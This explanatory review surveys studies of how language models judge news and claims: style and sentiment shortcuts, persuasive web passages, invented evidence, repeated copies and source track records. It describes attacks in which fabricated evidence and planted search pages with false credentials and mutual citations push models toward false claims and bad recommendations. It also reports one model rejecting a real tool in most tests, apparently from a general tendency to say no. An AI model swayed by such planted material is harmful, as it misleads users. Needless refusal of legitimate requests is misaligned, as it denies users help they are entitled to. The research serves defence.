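| Shortcut | How the researchers divided the articles | Random training sample | Pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive or negative | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Style | Subjective or neutral wording | 82.5% | 70.0% |
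| Topic | Sport, culture, business and health, or other subjects | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Perplexity | How unexpected the words are to GPT-2, an older language model | 79.1% | 25.6% |

The most damaging shortcut varied between datasets. Reversing sentiment did not lower accuracy on GossipCop, but on Pheme, a set of Twitter rumours, it cut DeBERTa's accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0%.

In a second test, the researchers created the cues themselves by having Llama 3 8B rewrite articles in opposite ways, such as with simple or complex words. They again reversed the pairing of cue and label between training and testing. When word choice was the cue, DeBERTa's accuracy, averaged over 16 collections, fell from 80.2% to 6.4%, close to the 0% that a detector relying only on word choice would score.

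Such a low score shows that detectors readily learn these cues, but it is weaker evidence of how much they use them after ordinary training. In this experiment the cue predicted every training label, so the detector could fit the training data without learning anything else. Wan and colleagues also found that detectors trained with sentiment as the cue got better at classifying the sentiment of unrelated texts, without being trained to do so.

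Their remedy is to have a language model paraphrase every text, summarise its facts or make it emotionally neutral before training and testing. They report improvements of up to 838%, a rise in accuracy from 6.8% to 63.9%. With sentiment as the cue, DeBERTa's best result was 45.4%, still worse than guessing. When the texts had no strong cue to remove, rewriting them usually lowered accuracy by a few points.

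### Small trained detectors and large prompted models

Wan and colleagues describe prompted models as robust to shortcuts. When word choice was the cue, Llama 3's accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 56.9%, and Mistral's rose slightly from 53.9%. But these models hadn't been trained on the articles, so they couldn't have learned the pairing that the test reversed. Their accuracy was also low to begin with, which left little room for it to fall. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether prompted models rely on style cues learned in pretraining.

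Wu and colleagues' results suggest that style can mislead language models even without training on the labelled articles, since LLaMA2-13B and GPT-3.5 did badly without it. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) repeated the style swap on three more recent prompted models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B judged 86.9% of the original LUN articles correctly, but only 37.1% under the most damaging combination of outlet styles. All three models fell below 50% in their worst case on each collection. On LUN their confidence stayed near 95%, so it wouldn't have warned a user about the errors.

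Singh and colleagues also restyled both true and false articles. Sober versions changed the results little, but sensational and emotional ones cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. The researchers caution that GPT-3.5 wrote all these versions and that its sensational prose might make the models worse at any task. They didn't test this by checking whether the models could still identify the topics of the same articles.

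When Tahmasebi and colleagues made true articles negative and fake ones positive, the two prompted models they tested lost only 4 to 5 points, but the counts for Llama 3.1 8B on GossipCop show that its judgments changed a great deal. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from those counts with the earlier formulas.

| Version | Fake articles judged fake | True articles judged fake | d′ | c |
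|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Neutral | 25% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Positive | 55% | 51% | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Negative | 64% | 54% | 0.24 | −0.23 |

An emotional tone, positive or negative, made the model much more likely to answer "fake", whether or not the article was true. When true articles were rewritten in a negative tone and fake ones in a positive tone, the model labeled 54% of the true articles fake, up from 20%, and 55% of the fake ones, up from 34%. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the F1 score fell only from 54.4 to 50.4.

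The model's sensitivity was already low, and it fell with every rewrite. Lost or altered facts could partly explain the drop. An expert who compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites found no factual changes in the ten neutral rewrites but some in three of the ten negative rewrites, mostly in quotations.

These prompted models are small by the standards of 2026. No published test seems to have swapped the styles of both true and false news for the leading models, and Lai's swap used only true articles. *Beyond Belief* (2026) comes closest for false messages, though it studied fraud instead of news. In one of its experiments, GPT-4o added signs of phishing, such as spelling mistakes and urgent wording, to deceptive notices while keeping every claim and request. Five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, then rated the notices and decided whether to comply.

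Credibility ratings changed by 0.40 to 1.40 points, but the rate of harmful actions changed by at most 8.4 percentage points. Gemini and two Gemma models became significantly less likely to act, while Qwen3-14B's actions didn't change with its lower rating. A style cue can therefore clearly change a model's stated opinion of a message but only slightly change what the model does. Lowering the rating may be reasonable, since real phishing messages often contain such mistakes.

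### What remains without evidence

Suppose a detector ignores style completely. It reads two sober reports that the county closed the Veldin bridge because of missing bolts. One says forty were missing and the other says fourteen. Both numbers are plausible, and neither text shows which one the inspectors found. Without outside evidence, the detector can only judge how well each report fits what it learned in training.

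Fact-checking datasets usually pair each claim with evidence, so they can be used to measure how accurately a model judges claims without the evidence. The score of a model that sees only the claim is called a claim-only baseline. In *HoVer* (2020), a dataset whose claims require facts from several documents, a model reached 63.7% accuracy with the claim alone and 81.2% with all the evidence.

*FactKG* (2023) gives two reasons why a claim-only model can beat guessing. The model may use relevant facts learned in pretraining, or patterns in how people write true and false claims. To help separate these, the researchers compared BERT, pretrained on Wikipedia, the source of the facts, with BlueBERT, pretrained on biomedical text. *FactGenius* (2024) applies the same explanation to a prompted Llama 3 8B.

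Some claims are suspect in both content and style. *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022) gives the example "Paying taxes is optional!!", which contradicts common sense and has two exclamation marks. A model that rejects it could be using either the content or the punctuation.

There is a limit to how accurate any such judge can be. Let p be the chance that a claim is true, given its text and everything the model already knows. The best strategy is to choose the likelier answer each time, so

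highest possible accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

If half the claims are 90% likely to be true and the other half are 60% likely, the limit on a detector's expected accuracy is 75%. Training the detector to ignore style can bring it closer to this limit by removing misleading habits, but it can't raise the limit. Where style is informative, as it was across the nine publishers Potthast and colleagues studied, ignoring it lowers the limit.

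Small trained detectors do especially badly when the wording of a claim has no clues to whether it is true. Wan and colleagues built two sets of short claims by putting right or wrong answers into plain sentences, such as "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". The detectors scored only slightly better than guessing. A large current model would get the capital of Greece right, but it would judge a claim about last week's bridge closure no better than the small detectors unless it looked the closure up.

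Giving a model evidence doesn't guarantee that it will compare the evidence with the claim. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) found that models for checking political claims often did best when given only the evidence. Adding the claim made little difference or reduced performance. A 2022 paper with the same main title concludes that such models rely on features typical of the evidence that accompanies fake news, without checking whether that evidence supports the claim.

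The balance between claim and evidence also depends on the dataset. According to *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), a model that saw only the claim did at least as well as one that saw only the evidence on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, even when the evidence leaked the fact-checkers' verdict. On PolitiFact claims, the claim-only model did much worse.

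*The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence also makes models, including GPT-5, more likely to believe false claims. But outside information can help a reader who uses it well. In Schuster and colleagues' study, a volunteer who judged about 100 of the machine-extended CNN articles from the text alone scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84.

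## What makes a web page convincing to a model

Most of the fake-news detectors judged one article at a time. A chatbot that searches the web usually reads several pages, which may disagree on a contested question. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested which page a model's answer agrees with in such cases and found that style mattered little. The models tested are now old (the strongest was an early GPT-4), but the result counts against the simplest account, that a sober tone and a few references are enough to convince a model.

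### Pages that disagree

The researchers had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions that people argue about, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for statements of each answer and took the top 20 results from each search. Two models labelled which answer each page supported, and the researchers dropped pages where the labels differed. From each remaining page they kept the passage closest in topic to the question. For LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the five models they tested, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

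The model saw one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, and had to answer yes or no using only the text. The measure of persuasion was a passage's win rate:

win rate = pairings in which the model gives the passage's answer ÷ all its pairings with opposing passages

Each passage was compared with at least five others, in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. A passage compared with six others would have 12 comparisons, and nine wins would give it a win rate of 75%.

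Similarity in meaning between the passage and the question strongly predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4. The GPT-4 result comes from only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models, so the exception may not mean much. Positive sentiment and predictable wording had only small effects, and reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary did not predict the win rate.

Wan, Wallace and Klein then edited the "yes" passages, mostly with Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model. Six edits made the wording more confident, technical or objective, or added scientific references, background information or an author's contact details. Four made the passage more relevant to the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, the relevance edits raised the win rate substantially, while the other six made no difference or lowered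 it.

The edit that best isolated relevance added an opening line that said the text was about the question and then repeated the question. The line added no facts and favoured neither answer, but it still made the text more convincing. Another relevance edit added a sentence that stated the answer outright, which made the passage's claim clearer as well as making the passage more relevant.

Some of the style edits also changed the claim. One original passage called landline phones "probably more secure" than mobiles, while the objective version said only that they "may offer more secure communication". A passage that hedges more could reasonably win less often. The scientific references are also a poor test because the instructions to Claude Instant didn't ask for real studies, so a model that gave the references no weight wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

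The test also left out web addresses and publication dates, which a careful reader would use. One passage described the Florida panther's decline and another its recovery, and without dates a model couldn't tell which was current. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that, when told the source, 13 open models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, even with the style held constant.

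Wan, Wallace and Klein asked models to rate each passage's credibility from one to five, but the ratings hardly predicted which passages the models favored. Similarly, the Qwen model in the later case could name the more reliable source but ignored that source's record when choosing between claims.

### A plausible method with impossible numbers

Newer models do respond to signs of rigour. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4 and two open models. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented the number. They measured the analyst's pull on the model:

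pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means the model went with the others, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a number alone had little pull. A plausible description of the method added a lot, and statistics added more.

Some of these statistics were impossible. In one version, the analyst had studied 2,400 customers and found that 75% stayed. The usual margin of error is

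1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The analyst claimed a margin of 0.03 points, which would take about 8 million customers. Yet across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics added about 74% as much pull as valid ones.

When the six models reviewed the customer claim alone, each identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. But in the chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the margin in its written reasoning only 29% of the time, and it still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. In one such case, the analyst's figure was 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Sonnet wrote "Something seems off" about the margin, then estimated 52–55%, a pull of 0.82 to 0.91 toward the analyst's figure.

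Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to make. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without that prompt.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
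| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The checklist helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap in trust between the two was at most 0.10 without the checklist and at least 0.11 with it, and it widened for every model. The researchers' conclusion that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, which they draw because Opus and Sonnet also trusted valid statistics less, therefore seems too pessimistic. However, the checklist named the flaws in advance, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

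Giving weight to a method is reasonable, because the method is a form of source evidence. The mistake was to give extra credit for numbers that the method could not have produced. Technical language alone wasn't enough, since a method that didn't suit the question had little effect on the estimates.

Pradhan and Goley suggest that the habit comes from nonfiction, specifically published analysis, where technical writing usually comes with good sources and the statistics are nearly always consistent. A model trained on such text gets little practice at noticing impossible statistics. They didn't test this explanation.

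These results don't contradict the 2024 study as much as they seem to. A reference added to a web page may have little to do with the disputed answer, whereas the analyst's method explains where the disputed number came from. The models are also much newer. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to repeat the 2024 edits on current models.

### False claims with better evidence

*The Facade of Truth* tests models with whole pieces of invented evidence. GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims, a third of them easy to recognise as false, a third medium and a third hard. It also wrote three pieces of evidence for each claim and revised them over five rounds to make them more credible. Other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). These are the average scores for the hard claims.

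| Model | No evidence | First draft | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 | 3.97 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 | 4.14 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 | 3.86 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 | 4.09 |
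| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.42 |

The first drafts hardly changed belief scores, and slightly lowered them for three models. The first revision raised scores by 0.85 to 1.85 points, while the next four together added no more than 0.40. It was harder to convince models of claims that contradicted well-known facts. GPT-5's average score for these claims rose from 1.19 to 2.91, still just below the middle of the scale.

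The evidence itself changed most in the first revision too.

| Feature of the evidence | First draft | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 22.7 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Mentions a date or time | 3.8% | 35.4% | 45.8% |
| Names one of five news outlets, such as the BBC | 0.8% | 17.4% | 28.2% |
| Names one of five scientific journals | 1.5% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

The journal figures may be too high, because the search terms included "science" and "cell", which are also ordinary words.

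One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone signals across Latin America. The first draft of the evidence for it was a social media comment from someone surprised by the news. By the third round, the evidence had become a report that Chile's national broadcaster had interviewed local astronomers about the danger. GPT-4.1 reviewed this version and wrote that the broadcaster and the interviews made it more credible, though it added that it couldn't check the segment.

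The revisions that added dates and famous names also removed conflicts with known facts, and in the eclipse example they turned a casual comment into something like a news report. Because the genre, source and content changed together, the revisions don't show whether the dates and names persuaded the models. Adding only the broadcaster's name to an otherwise identical text would show how much the name contributes.

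The rise in belief is also partly reasonable. An interview with astronomers, if it had taken place, would be better evidence than a surprised comment, and the prompt told models to base their answers on the evidence provided. Two human experts, relying on their own knowledge, rated 89.5% of a sample of 200 pieces of evidence as at least moderately credible. Because every claim in the table is false, the scores can't separate a change in how well models tell true claims from false ones (sensitivity) from a change in how readily they accept any claim (criterion).

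The effect on advice was smaller. The researchers took 800 claims that GPT-5 had recognised as false until it saw the evidence, and asked it everyday questions related to them. Its advice changed in 29% of cases. In the phishing experiment, too, models' opinions changed more than their actions.

As a defence, the researchers had a second model read the claim and evidence first and write a warning about what the evidence was meant to make people believe. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's score for hard claims after three rounds fell from 3.91 to 2.81, and the score for Qwen-turbo with reasoning fell from 4.05 to 2.71. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B lowered GPT-5's score only to 3.51. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have helped it recognise the pattern.

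The instructions asked for a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true. Good evidence for a true claim also implies this, so the method may detect support for a claim rather than deception. Scores for false claims alone don't show whether the warnings would lower belief in true claims just as much.

### How models rate news outlets

A model could rely on an outlet's reputation instead of judging the evidence on a page. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news outlets' home pages and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard's experts. The models agreed with the experts on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rated 35% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and GPT-4o mini did the same for 32%.

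Models were most likely to wrongly rate a reliable outlet "unreliable" if it leaned right. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models learned to associate some right-wing language with misinformation and applied that association to legitimate journalism. This explanation is plausible, but as with celebrity news, unequal false-alarm rates don't prove bias on their own.

Each model listed keywords to explain its rating. For reliable outlets these included "local news" and "evidence-based", and for unreliable ones "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of Trump and Biden. Keywords that only summarised the content were similar for both groups, so the models may have judged outlets more by how they covered a subject than by which subjects they covered.

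However, the models did fairly well without the pages. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 when given only an outlet's web address and 0.86 when given the home page. GPT-4o mini's scores were 0.77 and 0.79. Much of a rating may therefore come from what the model had already learned about the outlet, and the keywords may be explanations it produced to fit the rating. An outlet's reputation is real evidence about a source, but a model can't have learned the reputation of an outlet that appeared after its training.

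Loru and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 Italian volunteers who had no training in assessing news. Gemini and the volunteers each chose and ranked five of six criteria for judging an outlet, and both usually put factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently placed openness about ownership in its top three, while the volunteers often put it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

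This fits the 2024 finding that style mattered little to models, but Gemini ranked the criteria before it read any of the outlet's content, so the ranking may differ from what influenced its verdict. The comparison of verdicts also covered only 27 Italian outlets. Gemini rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets the volunteers trusted, but the volunteers' ratings had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

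### When a citation is evidence

Suppose a report about the Veldin bridge cites "County Inspection Report 14, page 3". The citation is a genre cue, because careful reporting often includes such details and anyone can type such a citation. It is also evidence if readers can look up the inspection report and if the writer would face consequences for a false citation, such as losing a job.

Some invented figures show why both conditions matter. If 60% of true reports and 20% of false ones contain a citation like this, its likelihood ratio is 3. Once hoaxers can add convincing citations with no effort, the share of false reports containing one might also rise to 60%. The ratio would then be 1, and an unchecked citation would no longer be evidence. But if the cited document supports the claim for 95% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, a citation that passes the check has a likelihood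 ratio of 19.

A model without search can't do this check, except perhaps for documents it remembers from training. It can treat the citation only as a cue, which is more reliable in a collection of court filings than on an anonymous website. It can still check whether a text is internally consistent, as with the analyst's impossible margin. The models often skipped that check when they had several sources to compare, so a lack of search explains only part of the problem.

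*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that chatbots with search invented only 1–2% of their citations and favoured sites near the top of Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. But a real page on a popular site may be wrong or may not support the sentence that cites it.

False pages can also cite one another. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed invented pages among the search results of 13 models and asked for recommendations on subjects such as health and finance. A single page with false credentials led to a bad recommendation in 14.2% of cases on average. Several pages that combined false credentials with citations to each other did so in 37.2%. Because the number of pages also changed, the increase can't be attributed to the citations alone. A model that followed the citations would have found only more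 invented pages, so a useful check has to reach a source the writer doesn't control.

Across all the kinds of invented page, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the false recommendation in 31.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But in a smaller test with no invented pages, Sonnet rejected OpenClaw, a real open-source framework for AI agents, in eight of ten cases. Some of its resistance may therefore come from a general tendency to say no.

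A swap test could show whether a model uses citations as cues or checks them. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) could supply the material, since its 5,490 examples pair real, fact-checked claims with evidence from the web. The model would judge each claim with a genuine citation, an equally plausible invented one, or none, both with and without search. If it believed the genuine and invented versions equally without search but differently with it, that would suggest it was checking the citations, whereas a model that used them only as cues would believe both versions equally in either condition.

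## Source records, repeated reports and hearsay

Readers can't always follow a citation, but they may know how often a source has been right before. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether models use such track records. They gave 13 models 48 separate questions about each of 500 invented scenarios. Some questions ask what the evidence is, and others ask for a conclusion based on it. The researchers never show a model its earlier answers, so naming the better source can't prompt it to rely on that source later.

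### Two observers exchange records

In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of an office's reference binder at 10:00. Two observers later disagree, one reporting the upper cabinet and the other the lower. Their evidence is equally weak because part of the binder's label is unreadable in both cases.

The scenario also lists eight earlier reports by each observer and whether each proved correct. In one version, the "upper cabinet" observer was right seven times out of eight and the "lower cabinet" observer four times. The other version swaps their records and changes nothing else.

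An observer who is right half the time about two cabinets provides no information. If the other observer really is right seven times in eight, that observer's report has a likelihood ratio of (7/8) ÷ (1/8), or 7. From even odds, the evidence favours the upper cabinet by 7 to 1 in the first version and the lower by 7 to 1 in the second. Eight reports are a small sample. A standard correction, adding one success and one failure to each record, reduces the ratio to 4, but the favoured cabinet still changes between versions.

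As the earlier source-swap example showed, GPT-6 Sol's choice followed the records completely, while Qwen3.8-27B's did not follow them at all. The swap had an effect of 88 percentage points for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4. Yet all six models identified the better observer at least 98.8% of the time.

The contrast between GPT-6 Sol and Qwen may have other causes. The Qwen models answered without written reasoning, while the commercial models ran on their default settings, which may include reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B's high score for naming the better observer also overstates how well it interpreted the records. When both observers had equally good records, it answered correctly in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol and 100% for Grok 4.3.

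A model that ignores the records isn't necessarily wrong about the binder either. It could stay with the trusted 10:00 record and disregard both observers, which is defensible when neither can show the whole label. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure only how much these answers change, not whether they are right.

### Independence, time and order

The benchmark uses the same method for other cues. It tests independence by having a second messenger either repeat the first observer's evidence or pass on a separate observation. It tests time with a report that describes either 08:00 or 12:00, and only the later one can overturn the trusted record from 10:00. It tests order by placing the report before or after the trusted record in the prompt, which shouldn't matter.

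The table shows how far each change moved the models' answers, in percentage points. A negative figure for order means the model favoured whatever came last.

| Model | Records exchanged | Second report independent | Later event | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
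| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

GPT-5.4 barely used sources' track records but was very sensitive to whether reports were independent. Repeating a report moved its answers by 2.7 points, and having a second person pass on the same evidence added 1.3, while a separate observation added 75. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished these cases less clearly. Repetition alone moved its answers by 17.3 points, nearly two-thirds of the effect of a separate observation. GPT-6 Sol was 23 points less likely to accept a report after reading it twice.

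Qwen3.5-27B's answers depended almost as much on the order of the text as on the time of the event. This is a fault, because the order carries no information about the binder.

These effects also depend on the scenario. For GPT-6 Sol, the independence effect was only 0.7 points in another set of scenarios that varied independence together with track records and evidence quality. The size of a cue's effect on a model in one set of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to its effect in others.

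The differences mostly disappeared when a trusted record gave the binder's location at the time in question, and every model in the table answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time. How a model weighs sources matters most while the evidence conflicts and nobody has settled the question, as in the first hours of a news story.

### Restating the evidence and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the track records, without giving them any new evidence. They added one of four texts before the final question:

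1. irrelevant text of about the same length, as a control
2. a prose restatement of the relevant facts, including each source's record
3. the same facts organised by source in a structured record
4. the structured record with a rule for weighing evidence

Under the rule, the model should consider the sources' records, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It should not count repeated reports as independent or rely on the order of the text. The rule doesn't favour either answer. These are the effects, in percentage points, of exchanging the records across all 500 scenarios.

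| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped both larger models. Organising them in a structured record added little, but the rule added 39 points for one model and 47 for the other. These models could therefore use a track record but often didn't unless prompted to. A user could easily add a similar rule to a prompt.

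The rule didn't make the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, use track records, although the model identified the better source about 86% of the time. The rule did have some effect, raising the model's response to independence from 36 to 58 points. Qwen3.8-27B wasn't part of this experiment, but in a separate test, adding the exact counts of correct reports left the effect of track records on it at zero.

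The added text also had side effects. Irrelevant text reduced Qwen3.5-27B's order effect from 42 points to 16, so some of the improvement in that effect did not come from better evidence. The same text raised Qwen3.5-9B's order effect from 17 to 35. The rule made Qwen3.5-27B respond less to the time of events than it did with the structured record alone. Adding such a rule can therefore change how a model uses other evidence, which is worth checking.

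### Why ten copies count once

Suppose a news agency reports that the county has closed the Veldin bridge, and such a report is three times as likely if the closure happened as if it didn't. Nine newspapers reprint the story without checking it. Their decision depends on what the agency sent, not on what happened at the bridge, so the reprints are equally likely whether the report is true or false:

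likelihood ratio of all ten = P(agency report | true) ÷ P(agency report | false) × P(nine reprints | report, true) ÷ P(nine reprints | report, false) = 3 × 1 = 3

Ten reporters who each investigated separately would give a likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A reader who starts at even odds and mistakes reprints of one report for independent reports would become nearly certain, when the evidence supports only a 75% chance.

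Reprints can add a little evidence if editors check stories before running them. If each of the nine editors independently rejects 5% of true agency stories and 10% of false ones, the reprints multiply the ratio by (0.95 ÷ 0.90)⁹, or about 1.6. This brings the ratio to about 4.9, still far closer to the value for one report than to the value for ten.

News outlets often publish near-copies of the same article. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' near-copies were not among the 200,000. In a labelled sample, most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed sharing.

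### Claims about people who don't exist

Metales and colleagues tested how models treat such copies by asking four models to judge claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in Lima." The models couldn't know anything about these people, so the reports were the only evidence. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 claims that the researchers designated as lies.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
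|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the lies. Three copies of a report, each under a different newspaper's name, persuaded Llama and phi4 far more often than one copy did. Ten copies were less persuasive than three, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. Gemini Pro responded more to varied wording, which is only slightly better evidence, since anyone can reword a story.

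A model that handled the note correctly would have the same figure in the last column as for a single report. Gemini Flash came closest. Llama and phi4 hardly responded to the note, while Gemini Pro overreacted and rejected all the lies, although it had accepted 64% of them after a single report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. The note seems to have worked as a general warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

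Accepting a lie here can be reasonable, because newspapers usually get birthplaces right and the prompt allowed only "true" or "false". When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the lies with one report, but for only 4% with three copies of the report. The copies led it to answer "true" when "unsure" was appropriate.

The models accepted true claims and lies about invented people at nearly the same rates. In signal detection terms, the copies changed the criterion (how readily the models accepted a claim), while sensitivity (how well they told true claims from lies) stayed close to zero.

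The researchers also tested claims about familiar facts, half of them lies and half genuine updates. For Gemini Flash, three copies of a report raised acceptance of the lies from 6% to 31% and of the updates from 6% to 39%. With three different wordings, acceptance reached 51% and 53%. Acceptance of lies and updates rose together because both contradicted what the model had learned in training and the supporting reports looked alike. Such a model can accept more real news by giving reports more weight, but it will then accept more false news too.

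Llama accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one newspaper, so for this model the number of outlets mattered more than the repetition. Attributing three identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News reduced phi4's acceptance from 90% to 55%. That may be reasonable, because three rival organisations wouldn't normally publish identical text.

### Removing the copies first

Some models ignore a note about copying, so Metales and colleagues removed the copies before the model saw them. They inserted invented and real-world claims into 15,084 real articles, grouped articles that seemed to be copies of one another, and showed the model one article from each group. Acceptance of copied lies fell from 57% to 9% for phi4 and from 56% to 7% for Llama. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2 points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama, which had accepted many true claims only because they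 were repeated. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers had used the same detector to find the copied articles.

Rewritten copies are harder to detect. A detector that looks for similar text missed all 600 rewrites that three language models produced. A second detector, which flags later articles that add no new names, dates or figures, caught most of them. With both detectors, phi4 accepted 14% of reworded lies, down from 67%, or 34% when the rewriter also invented details. But the second detector flagged only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from the same source, because journalists usually add new material. Neither detector helped when two sources had agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

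### Government records and repeated text

Schuster and colleagues found that models generally rank governments and newspapers above individuals, then tested whether repetition could reverse this ranking. They gave the models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations in plain tables, each labelled with a source. One table was attributed to a government agency, and the researchers added support for the opposing social media claim in three ways.

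| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 points |

Repeating the table affected the models' judgements much more than adding a second person as a source. Every model favoured the social media claim when the table was printed twice, although there was no new source. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, and the models still favoured the government's claim.

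This differs from GPT-5.4's small response to repetition in the binder scenarios and from Llama 3.2's rejection of three copies from one outlet, even though Schuster and colleagues tested the same Llama model. Their task was to choose between two conflicting tables, whereas the task in the other experiment was to judge whether a single claim was true. Repetition may influence a model more when it has to choose between two versions.

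The researchers also asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its choices showed.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to answer with a repeated table as the original model had answered without one, much as SheepDog learned to give one verdict on several versions of an article. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the repetition effect by 78–79% on kinds of source it hadn't included.

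### When the speaker's identity changes

A track record gives a reason to trust one source over another, but models also respond to descriptions that give little or no such reason. A person's nationality, for example, doesn't show how they know something or how often they have been right. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with various statements. All four, including the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, agreed less when the researchers attributed a statement to "a person from China" instead of "a person". The fall was larger for statements about politics and international relations.

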